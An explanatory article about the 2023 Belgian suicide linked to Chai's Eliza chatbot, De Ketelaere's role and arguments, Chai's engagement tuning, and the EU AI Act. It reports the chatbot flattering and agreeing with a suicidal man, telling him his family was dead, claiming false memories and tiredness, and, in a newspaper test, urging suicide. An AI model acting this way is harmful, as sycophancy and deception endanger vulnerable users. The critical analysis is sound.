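# Mieke De Ketelaere on AI risks after the 2023 Belgian chatbot suicide

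## The death, the newspaper report and De Ketelaere's part in it

Mieke De Ketelaere is a Belgian engineer who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and lectures on its risks. In March 2023 she helped make public the case of a young Belgian father who had died by suicide after talking for six weeks with a chatbot named Eliza. La Libre published the story on 28 March in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), which gave the man the pseudonym Pierre and called his widow Claire. De Ketelaere had put Claire in touch with the newspaper. She also gave it an interview about the chatbot and co-wrote an open letter asking for legal safeguards. La Libre printed part of the letter two days after the story.

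De Ketelaere came to the subject from industry. She recounts in *my story* that she studied electromechanical engineering in Belgium and technical cybernetics in Stuttgart, where she wrote a thesis on using neural networks to predict energy consumption, and then began a PhD in AI in Auckland but did not finish it. She has worked in data and analytics for about three decades, for employers including IBM, Microsoft, SAP and SAS, according to the profile in European Science-Media Hub's *Scientist*. In 2019 she became AI director at imec, a Belgian research centre for nanotechnology and digital technology, and she later advised it on strategy. She had also written a book to demystify AI for general readers. She is an adjunct professor at Vlerick Business School, whose *Mieke De Ketelaere* lists her course on sustainable, ethical and trustworthy AI.

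### Eliza, Chai and GPT-J

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words, which lets it hold a conversation. It replies by computing a likely continuation of the user's text, but that continuation may not be true or good for the reader. A companion chatbot is such a program presented as a friend or partner, usually with a name, a picture and a personality.

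Chai is an app that offers companion chatbots. Its maker, Chai Research, had a handful of employees and an office in Palo Alto, California. Co-founder William Beauchamp said the app had five million users. They could pick a character such as a "possessive girlfriend", or create their own by writing its first message, some facts for it to remember and a prompt to shape the conversation. Eliza was the default character, as Vice reported in *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), but a search for the name also turned up several Elizas that users had made, with different personalities, so the name alone does not show which one Pierre talked with. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT gave the same name in the 1960s to a program that answered people by rephrasing their own words, but Chai's character shares none of its workings. Users could send seventy free messages a day. After that, the app pressed them to subscribe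 for 14 euros a month, according to De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023).

Chai had built its chatbots on GPT-J, a language model that the research group EleutherAI released openly in 2021, so anyone could copy it and train it further. Chai did so, and its researchers described part of this training in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). They automatically collected signals from users' behaviour and trained a second model on them to score possible replies. The app could then discard low-scoring replies before the user saw them. In trials on groups of 10,000 new daily users, the average conversation grew by up to 70 percent, and user retention rose by more than 30 percent.

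Those trials show what the company was aiming for, although nothing ties Pierre's own conversations to them. By that measure, a distressed man who writes morning and evening counts as a success. Chai's other co-founder, Thomas Rialan, told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, which supplied the original model, because Chai itself had done all the work of making the model "more emotional, fun and engaging".

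### How the case became public

Claire told La Libre that the first signs of trouble had appeared about two years earlier. She and Pierre were in their thirties and had two young children. He was a researcher in the health sector, and his employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate. When the results of his latest publication disappointed him, he put the thesis aside and began to read about climate change, as thoroughly as he did everything else. He always kept *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on the exhaustion of the planet's resources, at hand. He drew away from his family, became very religious, and stopped believing in any human solution to global warming. He placed his remaining hope in technology and AI.

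He had been through a bad period a year earlier, long before he found Eliza. Claire pressed him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe treatment.

Pierre talked with Eliza throughout the last six weeks of his life. He told his wife not to worry because Eliza was a chatbot from an American start-up. At first she paid little attention, though he typed more and more frantically on his phone and laptop. She and her relatives understood what he had been writing only after his death, when they found the conversations on his devices.

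Claire's father emailed De Ketelaere about his daughter and son-in-law after hearing her on *Terzake*, a current affairs programme of the Flemish public broadcaster VRT. On the programme, she had discussed the sudden rise of ChatGPT and argued that the public should be able to demand more accountability and transparency from the technology giants. The email shocked her, and she agreed to meet Claire and her parents. She then put them in touch with La Libre and sat in on the interview, which lasted at least two hours. The newspaper later questioned her as an expert on the case she had brought to it. Lovens (2023) told readers about this double role in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*.

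La Libre also had access to the conversations, and judged that Eliza followed Pierre's reasoning almost every time, flattered him, never contradicted him and seemed to push him deeper into his worries. The exchange began soberly, with overpopulation, the limits of growth and how new technologies might address crises, but later turned strange. When Pierre worried about what would become of his wife and children, Eliza replied that they were dead. The chatbot also told him that he loved Eliza more than Claire, and that he and Eliza would live united in paradise.

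Claire noticed when the conversation became mystical. By her account, it was Pierre who raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would agree to look after the planet and save humanity through AI. The chatbot's replies did not discourage him, and De Standaard wrote that they seemed to encourage him. According to the summary in Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*, he also wrote openly of suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot did not try to dissuade him.

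Many accounts of the case wrongly identify Eliza as ChatGPT. Eliza ran on GPT-J, a model developed by EleutherAI, not by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The mistake is understandable because De Ketelaere had been on television to talk about ChatGPT when the family found her, and La Libre's main report introduced Eliza as a chatbot "using ChatGPT technology". *S'approprier l'intelligence artificielle et l'encadrer* (Lovens, 2023), the newspaper's editorial of the same day, described the technology as "similar". That is fair, because EleutherAI intended GPT-J as an open counterpart to GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends.

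Others were less careful about naming the model. An archived copy of The Brussels Times' English-language report has the headline *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (The Brussels Times, 2023). On 29 March the newspaper corrected its statement that OpenAI had developed the technology. In the incident monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, the entry *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (OECD, 2023) gives GPT-J in its summary but "ChatGPT-based chatbot" a few lines below. The distinction matters because anyone who wants to know who was responsible has to look at Chai, which tuned the model and chose its safeguards.

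### The test, the company and the state secretary

Reporters at De Standaard, a Flemish newspaper, tested the app by creating a character called Shirley and posing as a depressed user. A few of Shirley's replies were uplifting, but others sent moments later urged suicide. No alarm went off, and the app never suggested a specialised service, although most social networks do. It did have a filter for sexually explicit content, which users could turn off.

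The reporters had created this character themselves and were looking for harmful replies, so the test is not evidence of what six weeks with Eliza were like. It did show that a Chai chatbot could send such a reply to a user who presented himself as depressed, without anything in the app intervening. Because a second newspaper had found this gap with a different character, the evidence for it depends less on which excerpts La Libre chose.

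De Standaard sent Rialan a screenshot of the exchange at the end of the week before La Libre's report. He answered that the bots "are meant to be friends", that the company had never intended to harm anyone, and that a very small team was working hard to make the app safe. A few days later he sent back a screenshot of a message directing users to an aid organisation when suicide came up, which he said the chatbots had been displaying since Monday. La Libre published on a Tuesday, so the change seems to date from the day before.

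Beauchamp told Vice that the team had worked around the clock on the feature from the moment it heard of the death. But when Vice's reporters tried the app, they could still get dangerous material about suicide by asking for it directly. Belga News Agency put a short referral of the kind Chai promised under its own story, with the number of Belgium's Suicide Line, 1813.

Mathieu Michel, the Belgian state secretary for digitalisation, had spoken with the family the week before publication. In a statement covered in La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023), he wrote that it was essential to identify who was responsible for such an event, and that no technology could allow publishers of content to escape their responsibility. He also set up a working group to propose changes to the AI Act, the European Union's then-draft law on AI, which sets duties by level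 of risk.

On 7 June he took questions about ChatGPT and AI in a parliamentary committee. He argued that the European position on the law dated from before ChatGPT and that Belgium wanted to reopen the debate on the risk level of certain forms of AI. He also announced a campaign to make people aware of AI's risks. The summary of his answer in the *Compte rendu analytique* (2023) of the Chambre des représentants de Belgique contains no reference to Pierre's death.

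### The objection from VRT

The most serious criticism of the story came from VRT, the broadcaster whose programme had led the family to De Ketelaere. Tim Verheyden, a VRT journalist who covers technology's influence on society, wrote soon after publication that his newsroom and the magazine Knack had both known of the case for weeks, but that neither had been able to examine the link between the chatbot and the suicide objectively.

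Before an interview with the widow, VRT asked an intermediary some background questions. Verheyden described the intermediary as a leading AI expert contacted by the family. VRT asked about the company, and also whether Pierre had psychological problems before he discovered Eliza, might have had a psychosis, or was taking medication that can affect behaviour. According to Verheyden, the intermediary dismissed the questions about Pierre as intrusive and sensational, and replied that the individual case was not what mattered and that the goal was to prevent a repetition, give such chatbots a higher legal risk rating and educate people with little technical background. VRT decided not to take part in the interview, and was no longer welcome in any case.

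Verheyden did not name the intermediary. It is plausible to infer that it was De Ketelaere, because in La Libre's account the family wrote to her and she put them in touch with the paper, and because the aims Verheyden reports are close to those she set out in her own interview. His article is also one party's version of a private exchange.

There were good reasons for the refusal, whoever made it. Claire had been a widow for a few weeks and wanted to protect her children from the media, and questions about psychosis from a national broadcaster are hard to take in that position. But the broadcaster was right to ask them. Anyone who says that a chatbot led a man to his death has to know what else was going on in his life, and people who campaign for new rules on the basis of one case cannot reasonably dismiss its details as irrelevant.

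La Libre wrote that the family had not avoided any question in the interview, however sensitive. Its report covers some of what VRT wanted to know, since it includes the visit to the emergency department. It contains no diagnosis and no information on whether Pierre was taking medication in his last months.

Verheyden also argued that it is difficult to prove a direct link with the suicide from the very small part of six weeks of conversation that the newspaper had published. If the excerpt showed anything, in his view, it was that the chatbot did not stop the man. He thought a story "just a little too simple" was being pushed very hard.

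Claire has no doubt that her husband would still be alive without Eliza. According to La Libre, the psychiatrist Pierre consulted from time to time, who was not the emergency department doctor, has the same feeling. Both opinions have some value, because Claire lived with Pierre and read the conversations afterwards, and the psychiatrist knew him as a patient. But La Libre gave no reasons for the psychiatrist's view, and both were judging what would have happened if Pierre had never opened the app, which even a complete chat log cannot show.

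The excerpts can show how the chatbot behaved, and Verheyden seems too lenient on it. A reply telling a frightened father that his family is dead does more than fail to stop him. But his climate despair, isolation and earlier crisis all came before Eliza, so the chatbot was at most one cause among several. Claire's belief could still be true, because one of several causes can be decisive. The OECD entry's description of the death as a direct result of the AI system goes further than the published evidence allows.

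Verheyden also asked whether anyone should expect a chatbot, which is only software, to stop a person from taking his life. But he acknowledged that it could refer people to suicide prevention services, and that critics had been denouncing the lack of such a safeguard for some time. De Ketelaere went further, telling Lovens that the chat should have stopped or warned Pierre as soon as the word suicide came up. One can agree with either of them without knowing what caused Pierre's death. Chai produced a first version of the warning within days of receiving a screenshot from a newspaper.

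## Her explanation of what went wrong with the chatbot

De Ketelaere told Lovens that Pierre's first exchanges with Eliza looked like any conversation with a chatbot. She grew suspicious when she reached replies full of exclamation marks and phrases such as "Oh, God no…" and "Work sucks". At first she thought developers might be typing into the chat themselves. She joined the online discussions of the people who made characters for Chai, and learned that they could not write to users live but could load a character with any dialogue they liked, including extracts from conversations between humans. She still concluded that someone was "having fun with Pierre" through the chatbot.

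The mechanism she had found is real. It does not follow that a manipulator stood behind Eliza.

### How a persona steers the model

Eighteen days after the interview, De Ketelaere and Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, described the mechanism in more detail in a data protection complaint, *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023). They wrote that a Chai user could give a character facts to remember, including its way of speaking and its attitude to the user, and a prompt that set a scene or gave a sample of the conversation the user wanted. Together these traits and sample lines make up a persona.

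Writing a persona does not retrain the model. Dewitte and De Ketelaere inferred that the app attached the persona to every message a user sent. The model would then receive one long text, with the character's traits and sample dialogue at the top and the recent conversation below. It continues that text one word at a time.

If the traits include jealousy, the character in the sample dialogue might sulk whenever the other speaker mentions a girlfriend. When a real user then mentions his wife, a sulking reply becomes a likely continuation because it follows the pattern in the text above. The same model with the persona of a cheerful librarian will answer that message differently.

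Makers could also set the "temperature", which controls how random the replies are. If the model gives a candidate word the score s, the app picks that word with a probability proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature. At a low temperature, the app nearly always picks the most likely word. Raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely words more often, so the character becomes livelier and harder to predict.

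De Ketelaere listed for Lovens some traits that makers could choose, including "jealous", "controlling" and "depressed". Eliza's remark that Pierre loved the chatbot more than his wife is the kind of thing a jealous persona would produce. So De Ketelaere was right that a few lines written by a stranger can shape what an isolated man reads every evening. But a persona's maker writes it once for all users and knows nothing about them individually. And if Pierre used the app's default Eliza, the company probably wrote its persona, not one of the amateurs De Ketelaere had been watching.

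More simply, the model could also have learned the human-sounding phrases from its training text, without anyone importing dialogue. Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland. Novels often contain exclamations like "Oh, God no". Dewitte and De Ketelaere noted that GPT-J's original training text already included books and film subtitles.

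De Ketelaere told Lovens that outsiders knew nothing about the data behind the chatbot. This was an overstatement, because EleutherAI had published the training data for GPT-J, the model the chatbot was built on. But her claim was fair for the data Chai added. Beauchamp told Vice only that the company had trained its AI on the "largest conversational dataset in the world".

### Whether Eliza could remember

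De Ketelaere's clearest example of manipulation was Eliza's claim to remember an earlier discussion with Pierre. She called this a lie, because "a chatbot does not remember". In her view, such a bot makes excuses, such as being tired or having had a busy day.

A language model like GPT-J stores nothing about a user between replies. The app creates the appearance of memory by resending earlier parts of the conversation with each new message. The model's context window, the longest text it can process at once, limits how much the app can send. GPT-J's window holds 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is roughly 1,500 English words for the persona, the conversation and the new reply together.

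If a user mentioned his children twenty messages ago, that message is probably still in the context window, so the model can use it. Once the conversation outgrows the window, the app has to leave something out, usually the oldest messages. At forty tokens a message, fewer than fifty messages would fit. Pierre wrote morning and evening for six weeks, so his conversation must have outgrown the window many times.

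An app can get around the limit by saving facts about the user and inserting them again later. Dewitte and De Ketelaere themselves wrote that Chai's chatbots would remember what users had shared in previous conversations. De Ketelaere seems to have dropped the unqualified claim within weeks. In *The ethical and legal implications of generative AI chatbots*, her slides for a public debate that May, De Ketelaere (2023) listed past conversations among a companion chatbot's inputs and quoted another app, SoulmateAI, on its plans for a memory that would reach back one or two days at first and further later on. The announcement of her lecture *The chatbot trap* describes a companion that "remembers what matters to you".

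A narrower version of it holds up. A model can write "I remember" when the phrase suits the conversation, even if the earlier exchange is no longer in its context window, and the user cannot tell whether it is. Eliza's statement may have been accurate if it referred to something from ten minutes before, but it was probably invented if it referred to a conversation three weeks earlier, unless the app had saved the details. "Lie" is a poor word for either case, because a lie requires an intention to deceive and nobody has shown that the program had one. The claim about a busy day is different because no memory system could make it true, and a company that lets its product talk this way to lonely people is responsible for the deception.

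### Tuning for longer conversations

Chai had tuned the system underneath its characters to keep people talking, as Pierre did, and this could also explain what went wrong, without a prankster. De Ketelaere came close to this explanation when she told Lovens that Chai was a start-up trying to make money with companion chatbots, but she put more emphasis on the community of developers.

Irvine and colleagues trained the model that scored Chai's replies on labels derived from users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging only if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. Another version counted a reply as bad if the user had pressed the button to ask for a different one. The app then showed the highest-scoring of four candidate replies.

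Chai's researchers found that, with 12 million training examples, scoring replies by whether the user would continue lengthened the average conversation by about 51 percent, while scoring them by the button lengthened it by about 21 percent. In a separate trial with new users, though, scoring by the button raised retention over thirty days more, by 25 percent compared with 12 percent. Combining the two methods raised it the most.

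Neither label reflects whether a reply was true or helped the user. The researchers' main measure of success, conversation length, also left out the heaviest users. It counted only conversations of up to 100 messages, because a few enormous ones made the average unstable. On a single day in October 2022, the platform had 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2 percent, or more than 6,000, had over 500. A man who talks to a chatbot for six weeks belongs in that last group.

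It is unclear whether this scoring explains Eliza's behaviour. La Libre wrote that it was as if someone had programmed the chatbot to reinforce Pierre's convictions and moods. Agreeable replies plausibly keep a conversation going, in which case the scoring would favour them. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure agreement, and some users in their trials got a chatbot without any scoring. Pierre's version may also have differed from the published one. Chai's founders told Vice that they had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which scores like these change the model itself, whereas in the published experiments the scores were only used to choose among finished replies.

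The agreement could even come from the base model, since a program that continues text will tend to continue a despairing text in the same tone. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run Pierre's messages through the same model again, with and without the persona and the scoring, which only Chai could do.

Engagement tuning is still the more promising explanation. Chai's own researchers documented it, and it could affect every character, no matter who had written the persona. It also fits what De Ketelaere saw in the community. She and Dewitte report that Chai publicly ranked users' chatbots by engagement and average conversation length, which gave the amateurs the same target as the company. De Ketelaere herself moved toward this explanation, and one of her slides in May had the heading "Focus on the profit, not on people". *Companionship without privacy*, from a collective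 she belongs to, describes a similar business model, in which providers of companion apps keep users engaged by creating emotional intimacy.

### An ordinary app

"We are in the dark web," De Ketelaere told Lovens after describing the people who made the characters. One called himself "Pervert Bully", and she had traced others to England, India and the United States through the phone numbers they left on WhatsApp.

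Chai was not on the dark web, which consists of sites that people can reach only with special software that hides who runs and visits them. Reporters at De Standaard downloaded the app, and Dewitte and De Ketelaere gave its addresses in Google's and Apple's stores. People who left their mobile numbers in a WhatsApp group were also making little effort to hide.

She may have meant the phrase loosely, for an unsupervised part of the internet. The mistake still matters because it draws attention to anonymous hobbyists and away from companies that can act, such as app store operators, which can demand changes to an app or remove it. In her May slides, she noted that Apple had been the first to react, on 20 April, and that users were already working out ways around it.

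The phrase also makes the danger sound remote. De Ketelaere worried in the interview about what would happen if children came across a chatbot like Eliza, and some children have since used the same app, Chai. In a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 1 percent had used it, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. eSafety also questioned Chai and three other providers about their practices from July to September 2025, and none of the four had robust age checks.

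### The comparison with medicines

De Ketelaere's broadest criticism was that companies had put a very powerful tool on the internet without testing its effects on people. She said a biopharmacy company has to look for side effects before it sells a new treatment, but she saw "the exact opposite" with ChatGPT and other chatbots.

In the next step of her explanation, the English translation of the interview on her website has her say that engineers take responsibility for understanding how technology affects users, and then that only competition drives them. The first statement is almost certainly missing a negative. She made the same point clearly in *Challenging AI with Geertrui Mieke de Ketelaere*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, where she said that engineers love technology and will do whatever they can with it, but "tend to forget" its impact on people and the planet.

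Chai had tested its chatbots on users with control groups, as drug researchers do. Irvine and colleagues found that one extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3 percent, but they did not report whether anyone felt worse. This makes De Ketelaere's complaint more serious, because the company already had the means to look for side effects.

In *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023), a consumer complaint from that June, other critics strongly doubted that Chai had assessed the risks before launch. They also found that neither the website, the terms of use nor the app stores adequately warned about harmful replies.

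The comparison with medicine is limited because every box of a medicine contains the same substance, while a chatbot's replies depend on the persona, the conversation so far and the version the company is running that week. A trial like Chai's would also be far too small to detect an effect on suicide. At a rate of fifteen suicides per 100,000 people a year, 10,000 users would have about 0.12 suicides in thirty days on average, so the trial would almost certainly miss a doubling of the risk.

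Scripted tests are cheaper and more useful here. Testers pose as distressed users and look for dangerous replies, as De Standaard's reporters did without any help from the company. Developers call the systematic version red-teaming. By 2025 some companies were doing this and publishing results. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. Companion app makers were less consistent. eSafety found that Nomi and Chub AI did not red-team all of their models, and that Chai did not check the output of all of its models.

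### When a user mentions suicide

De Ketelaere's most concrete demand was that chatbots stop or give a warning at the first mention of suicide. She said that in Pierre's case the exchange had continued "as if nothing had happened".

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to 1.2 million people a week. A badly designed response could reach that many people, though the estimate does not show that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal.

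A warning seems the least a company could offer. Character.AI, a larger competitor of Chai, told eSafety that it directed users to help when it detected self-harm. Chai did not do this between July and September 2025, more than two years after Rialan had sent De Standaard a screenshot of a message directing users to help. When Chai's system flagged a prompt as inappropriate, a separate model told the user so, which means someone who had just admitted to suicidal thoughts would be reprimanded without being given a phone number. After receiving eSafety's questions, Chai reported changes, including redirecting prompts linked to certain harms in real time.

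Stopping the chat is harder to defend. The person may have told nobody else that he is suicidal, and the chatbot would cut him off as soon as he told it. He may also learn to avoid the word next time. De Ketelaere was aware of the problem. One of the slides she showed in May was about people who come to rely on these chatbots and the "danger of shutting down". Vice reported that some users of Replika, another companion app, went through mental health crises after the company restricted its erotic roleplay. Because the company was changing its product rather than responding to a suicidal message, the report supports the objection only indirectly.

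Automatic hotline messages can also fail. The same notice every time may feel like a brush-off. A filter that reacts to a single word will interrupt someone who is mourning a friend, and may miss a man who talks of sacrificing himself for the planet. These problems are reasons to design the message well and have the system consider more than one word, but they hardly justify sending nothing.

The case of Adam Raine shows why a referral may not be enough. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him, and that no one had ended the conversations even though OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. Both accounts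 could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and go along with the user in the next. Chai's first fix in 2023 had a similar weakness, because it put a notice under the reply without changing the reply itself.

The lawsuit also undercuts De Ketelaere's claim to Lovens that people should worry less about ChatGPT than about developers on the dark web. She had reasoned that OpenAI and Microsoft could not do whatever they wanted. OpenAI did have more safeguards than Chai, but after the Raines sued, it acknowledged that those safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

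Most tests do not cover conversations that long. In a study published in August 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini thirty questions about suicide, a hundred times each. None directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but they did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. The researchers asked each question separately, so the results are little guide to how a chatbot would respond in the sixth week of a conversation.

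The warning is the better of De Ketelaere's two options, provided that the chatbot's behaviour also changes. The chatbot should drop its persona and keep talking long enough to help the user reach a person.

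## The open letter and her calls for regulation

When Lovens asked what Belgium and the European Union could do, De Ketelaere called for large awareness campaigns for doctors, psychiatrists and psychologists as well as the general public, because she thought anyone opening a chatbot ran "a great risk of being manipulated". She also wanted the European Commission to learn about cases like Pierre's and move chatbots from "acceptable risk" to "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" in the draft AI Act.

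The Commission had proposed the law in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems mainly by what people would use them for. It would ban a few practices as an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring by public authorities. It listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Companies could sell systems for these uses only after assessing the risks, testing the system, documenting it and arranging for human oversight. For chatbots, the draft required only that users know they were dealing with a machine. Makers of most other software would have no new duties.

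The chatbots' level is usually called "limited risk", but De Ketelaere's description of it was correct in substance. At that level, Chai would have had to tell its users that Eliza was a machine, but Pierre already knew this.

The draft also included a ban on manipulation, but it would not have helped Pierre much. A month before the story appeared, Cohen's *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described it as a ban on subliminal techniques and on exploiting the vulnerabilities of specific groups. Pierre could read Eliza's messages on the screen, so they were hardly subliminal. The draft defined the groups by age or disability. Pierre was a researcher in his thirties, and an emergency psychiatrist had seen no reason to treat him, so he probably would not have qualified.

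Putting chatbots in the "unacceptable" category, one of De Ketelaere's two alternatives, would have taken ChatGPT and every bank's helpdesk assistant off the European market. She can hardly have wanted that, since she told Lovens in the same interview that the new chatbots could be very interesting tools for certain tasks. "High risk", her other alternative, is the more sensible reading of her request.

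### What the open letter contained

When the interview appeared, De Ketelaere and four colleagues were about to publish an open letter. Her co-initiators were Nathalie Smuha and Pierre Dewitte of KU Leuven, Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna and Yves Poullet of the University of Namur. La Libre's printed version of 30 March lists fifty co-signatories from universities and the professions, including lawyers, engineers, doctors, philosophers and criminologists. KU Leuven published an English text titled "We are not ready for manipulative AI – urgent need for action". *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) dates the English text to 3 April and treats it as a second letter, but the same five people initiated both.

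The initiators wrote that most users know a chatbot is not human, but that it is human nature to react emotionally to realistic interactions, "even without wanting" to. Knowing that it is a chatbot therefore gives users little protection, and neither does a label that tells them so. Such reactions can lead to dependence. AlterNet's *Widow says AI chatbot encouraged husband to commit suicide* quotes Dewitte, who told the newspaper Le Soir that he saw "an extremely strong emotional dependence" and a lack of safeguards in Pierre's case.

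From this they concluded that "everyone is vulnerable", including people outside the groups that the draft law protected. They thought the danger was greatest for lonely and depressed people with few friends, the people whom makers of such chatbots like to say they help most.

This was their answer to the suspicion that Pierre was simply too fragile for a harmless product, and it goes too far. Even if everyone reacts emotionally, most of Chai's users presumably came away without serious harm. A more modest claim would have been enough, because a product dangerous mainly to people who feel lonely most of the time would still be dangerous to tens of millions of Europeans. Krook cites the first EU-wide survey of loneliness, in which 13 percent of respondents had felt lonely most or all of the time over the previous four weeks.

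The initiators also anticipated the objection that people write harmful things too. They replied that AI systems work on a much larger scale and can do correspondingly more damage. They added that a person who had written Eliza's messages would have been guilty of incitement to suicide and failing to help someone in need, crimes for which people go to prison.

The scale argument applies to benefits as well as harms, because a chatbot can also comfort people on a large scale. The comparison with a human culprit is better, because nobody would tolerate such conduct from a person, yet nobody is clearly accountable when a program produces it. But the comparison does not settle who should be accountable. Krook points out that prosecutors would find it hard or impossible to prove criminal intent in an AI system, so they would have to look for it among the people who built or tuned the program.

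The letter's signatories wrote that developers should, at the very least, release such tools only once safeguards against harmful effects existed, which is similar to De Ketelaere's comparison with medicines. They called for an awareness campaign, education at every level, research into AI's effects on fundamental rights, and a public debate on the role people want AI to play in society. They also urged governments to adopt a protective legal framework as soon as possible, with solid guarantees and preventive checks.

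The open letter was less specific about the AI Act than De Ketelaere had been. Its signatories objected that the draft did not classify chatbots as such as high-risk, and that it banned manipulation only where it caused "physical or mental harm", which is hard to prove. They hoped that member states and members of parliament would strengthen the text. They expected it to apply in 2025 at the earliest, which they called too little, too late.

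### The pause letter

The Belgian letter appeared in the same week as a much more famous one. Lovens (2023) reported in *Des risques majeurs pour l'humanité* that Elon Musk and hundreds of experts had called for a six-month pause in research on AI more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in mid-March. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had organised the appeal. Its signatories asked whether humanity should develop minds that might eventually outnumber and replace it, and whether it should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

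Musk and his co-signatories wanted to pause the training of future models above a certain level of ability, while De Ketelaere and her co-signatories were worried about a product that anyone could already download. Chai could have continued as before even if every laboratory had obeyed the pause, because its chatbot ran on GPT-J, which was far weaker than GPT-4 but could still respond harmfully to a desperate person.

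Some critics thought the pause letter drew attention away from harms of this kind. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* agreed that misinformation, effects on jobs and safety were real problems, "but not in the way the letter implies". Pierre's death is a good example of harm from an existing system, but the fact that a weak model can be dangerous is no reason to worry less about stronger ones.

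The two camps were also closer than their quarrel suggests. The Future of Life Institute (2022) had published a paper on manipulation and the AI Act more than a year before Pierre's story appeared. In it, the institute quoted the Commission's explanation of the draft, in which the Commission wrote that existing data protection, consumer and digital services law could cover other manipulative practices that affect adults. De Ketelaere and her colleagues disputed the same assumption.

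The pause did not happen, and The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the appeal had no effect on the industry's pace. When the institute launched a new appeal in 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a "proposal to require adequate safety measures" rather than a moratorium in the usual sense. The Belgian signatories had asked for similar measures on a smaller scale in 2023.

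### Would the ban on manipulation reach Eliza?

European lawmakers strengthened the text. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, so the signatories' guess of 2025 was correct for the bans. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on manipulation now has four conditions. The system must use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must take a decision as a result that they would not otherwise have taken. The decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

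The harm in Pierre's case is beyond dispute, and the wording "aim or effect" means a regulator would not have to show that Chai wanted anyone to die. The other conditions are much harder to meet. Neither his widow nor his psychiatrist could settle whether Pierre would have made the same decision without Eliza.

It is also doubtful whether anyone used a purposefully manipulative technique. Chai could say that it tuned the replies for engagement, which every entertainment business pursues, and that any distortion was accidental. A regulator would have a stronger case arguing deception, since a chatbot that says it had a busy day is deceiving the user, but would then have to link that small untruth to a fatal decision.

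De Ketelaere's weaker explanation of the case, that a hobbyist deliberately made Eliza jealous and controlling, would hold up better in court because it would look like purposeful manipulation. But the Act largely exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so the hobbyist would probably escape liability and the regulator would have to turn back to Chai.

A separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is also broader than in the draft. Besides age and disability, it now covers a person's "specific social or economic situation", with extreme poverty as the standard example. It does not list loneliness or despair about the climate, and without a diagnosis Pierre's state of mind would be difficult to present as a disability.

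Krook reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. The Act does cover harm that builds up over time, but Krook thinks it unlikely to prevent the harm that long conversations with a chatbot can do. The chatbot mirrors the user's mood, the user becomes a little gloomier and writes again, and after some weeks he may do something he would never have considered at the start. No single message need be alarming. A compliment such as "Few people see this as clearly as you do" may become harmful by the fortieth evening, but an inspector who tests a chatbot for an hour would find nothing to object to.

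This account of the mechanism is plausible and fits the conversations that La Libre described. Krook is less convincing in calling the case an "almost textbook example of AI manipulation". Krook defines manipulation as requiring an intention to change someone's decision, and nobody has shown that anyone at Chai, or the program itself, had one. A regulator would face the same lack of evidence. The ban could work against a company whose internal documents showed that it knew its chatbot was making vulnerable users dependent and continued anyway, but on the published evidence, it probably would not have applied to Eliza.

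### What a high-risk label would change

The high-risk category De Ketelaere asked for would avoid much of this trouble, because its duties apply before anyone comes to harm and without proof of manipulation. Chai would have had to look for foreseeable dangers, test for them and keep automatic logs, which might have shown which version of the Eliza chatbot Pierre was using. It would also have had to report a death to the authorities within ten days of suspecting a link with its product.

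Lawmakers left companionship off the high-risk list, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that the vast majority of consumer AI systems fall outside the high-risk categories. The Commission can add uses on its own only within the eight areas, so the European Parliament and the member states would have to approve a category for companion chatbots.

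Even if lawmakers had done everything De Ketelaere asked in 2023, the strict requirements for such a category would not apply yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to December 2027. The Commission proposed this package of changes to EU digital law in November 2025 to lighten the burden on companies.

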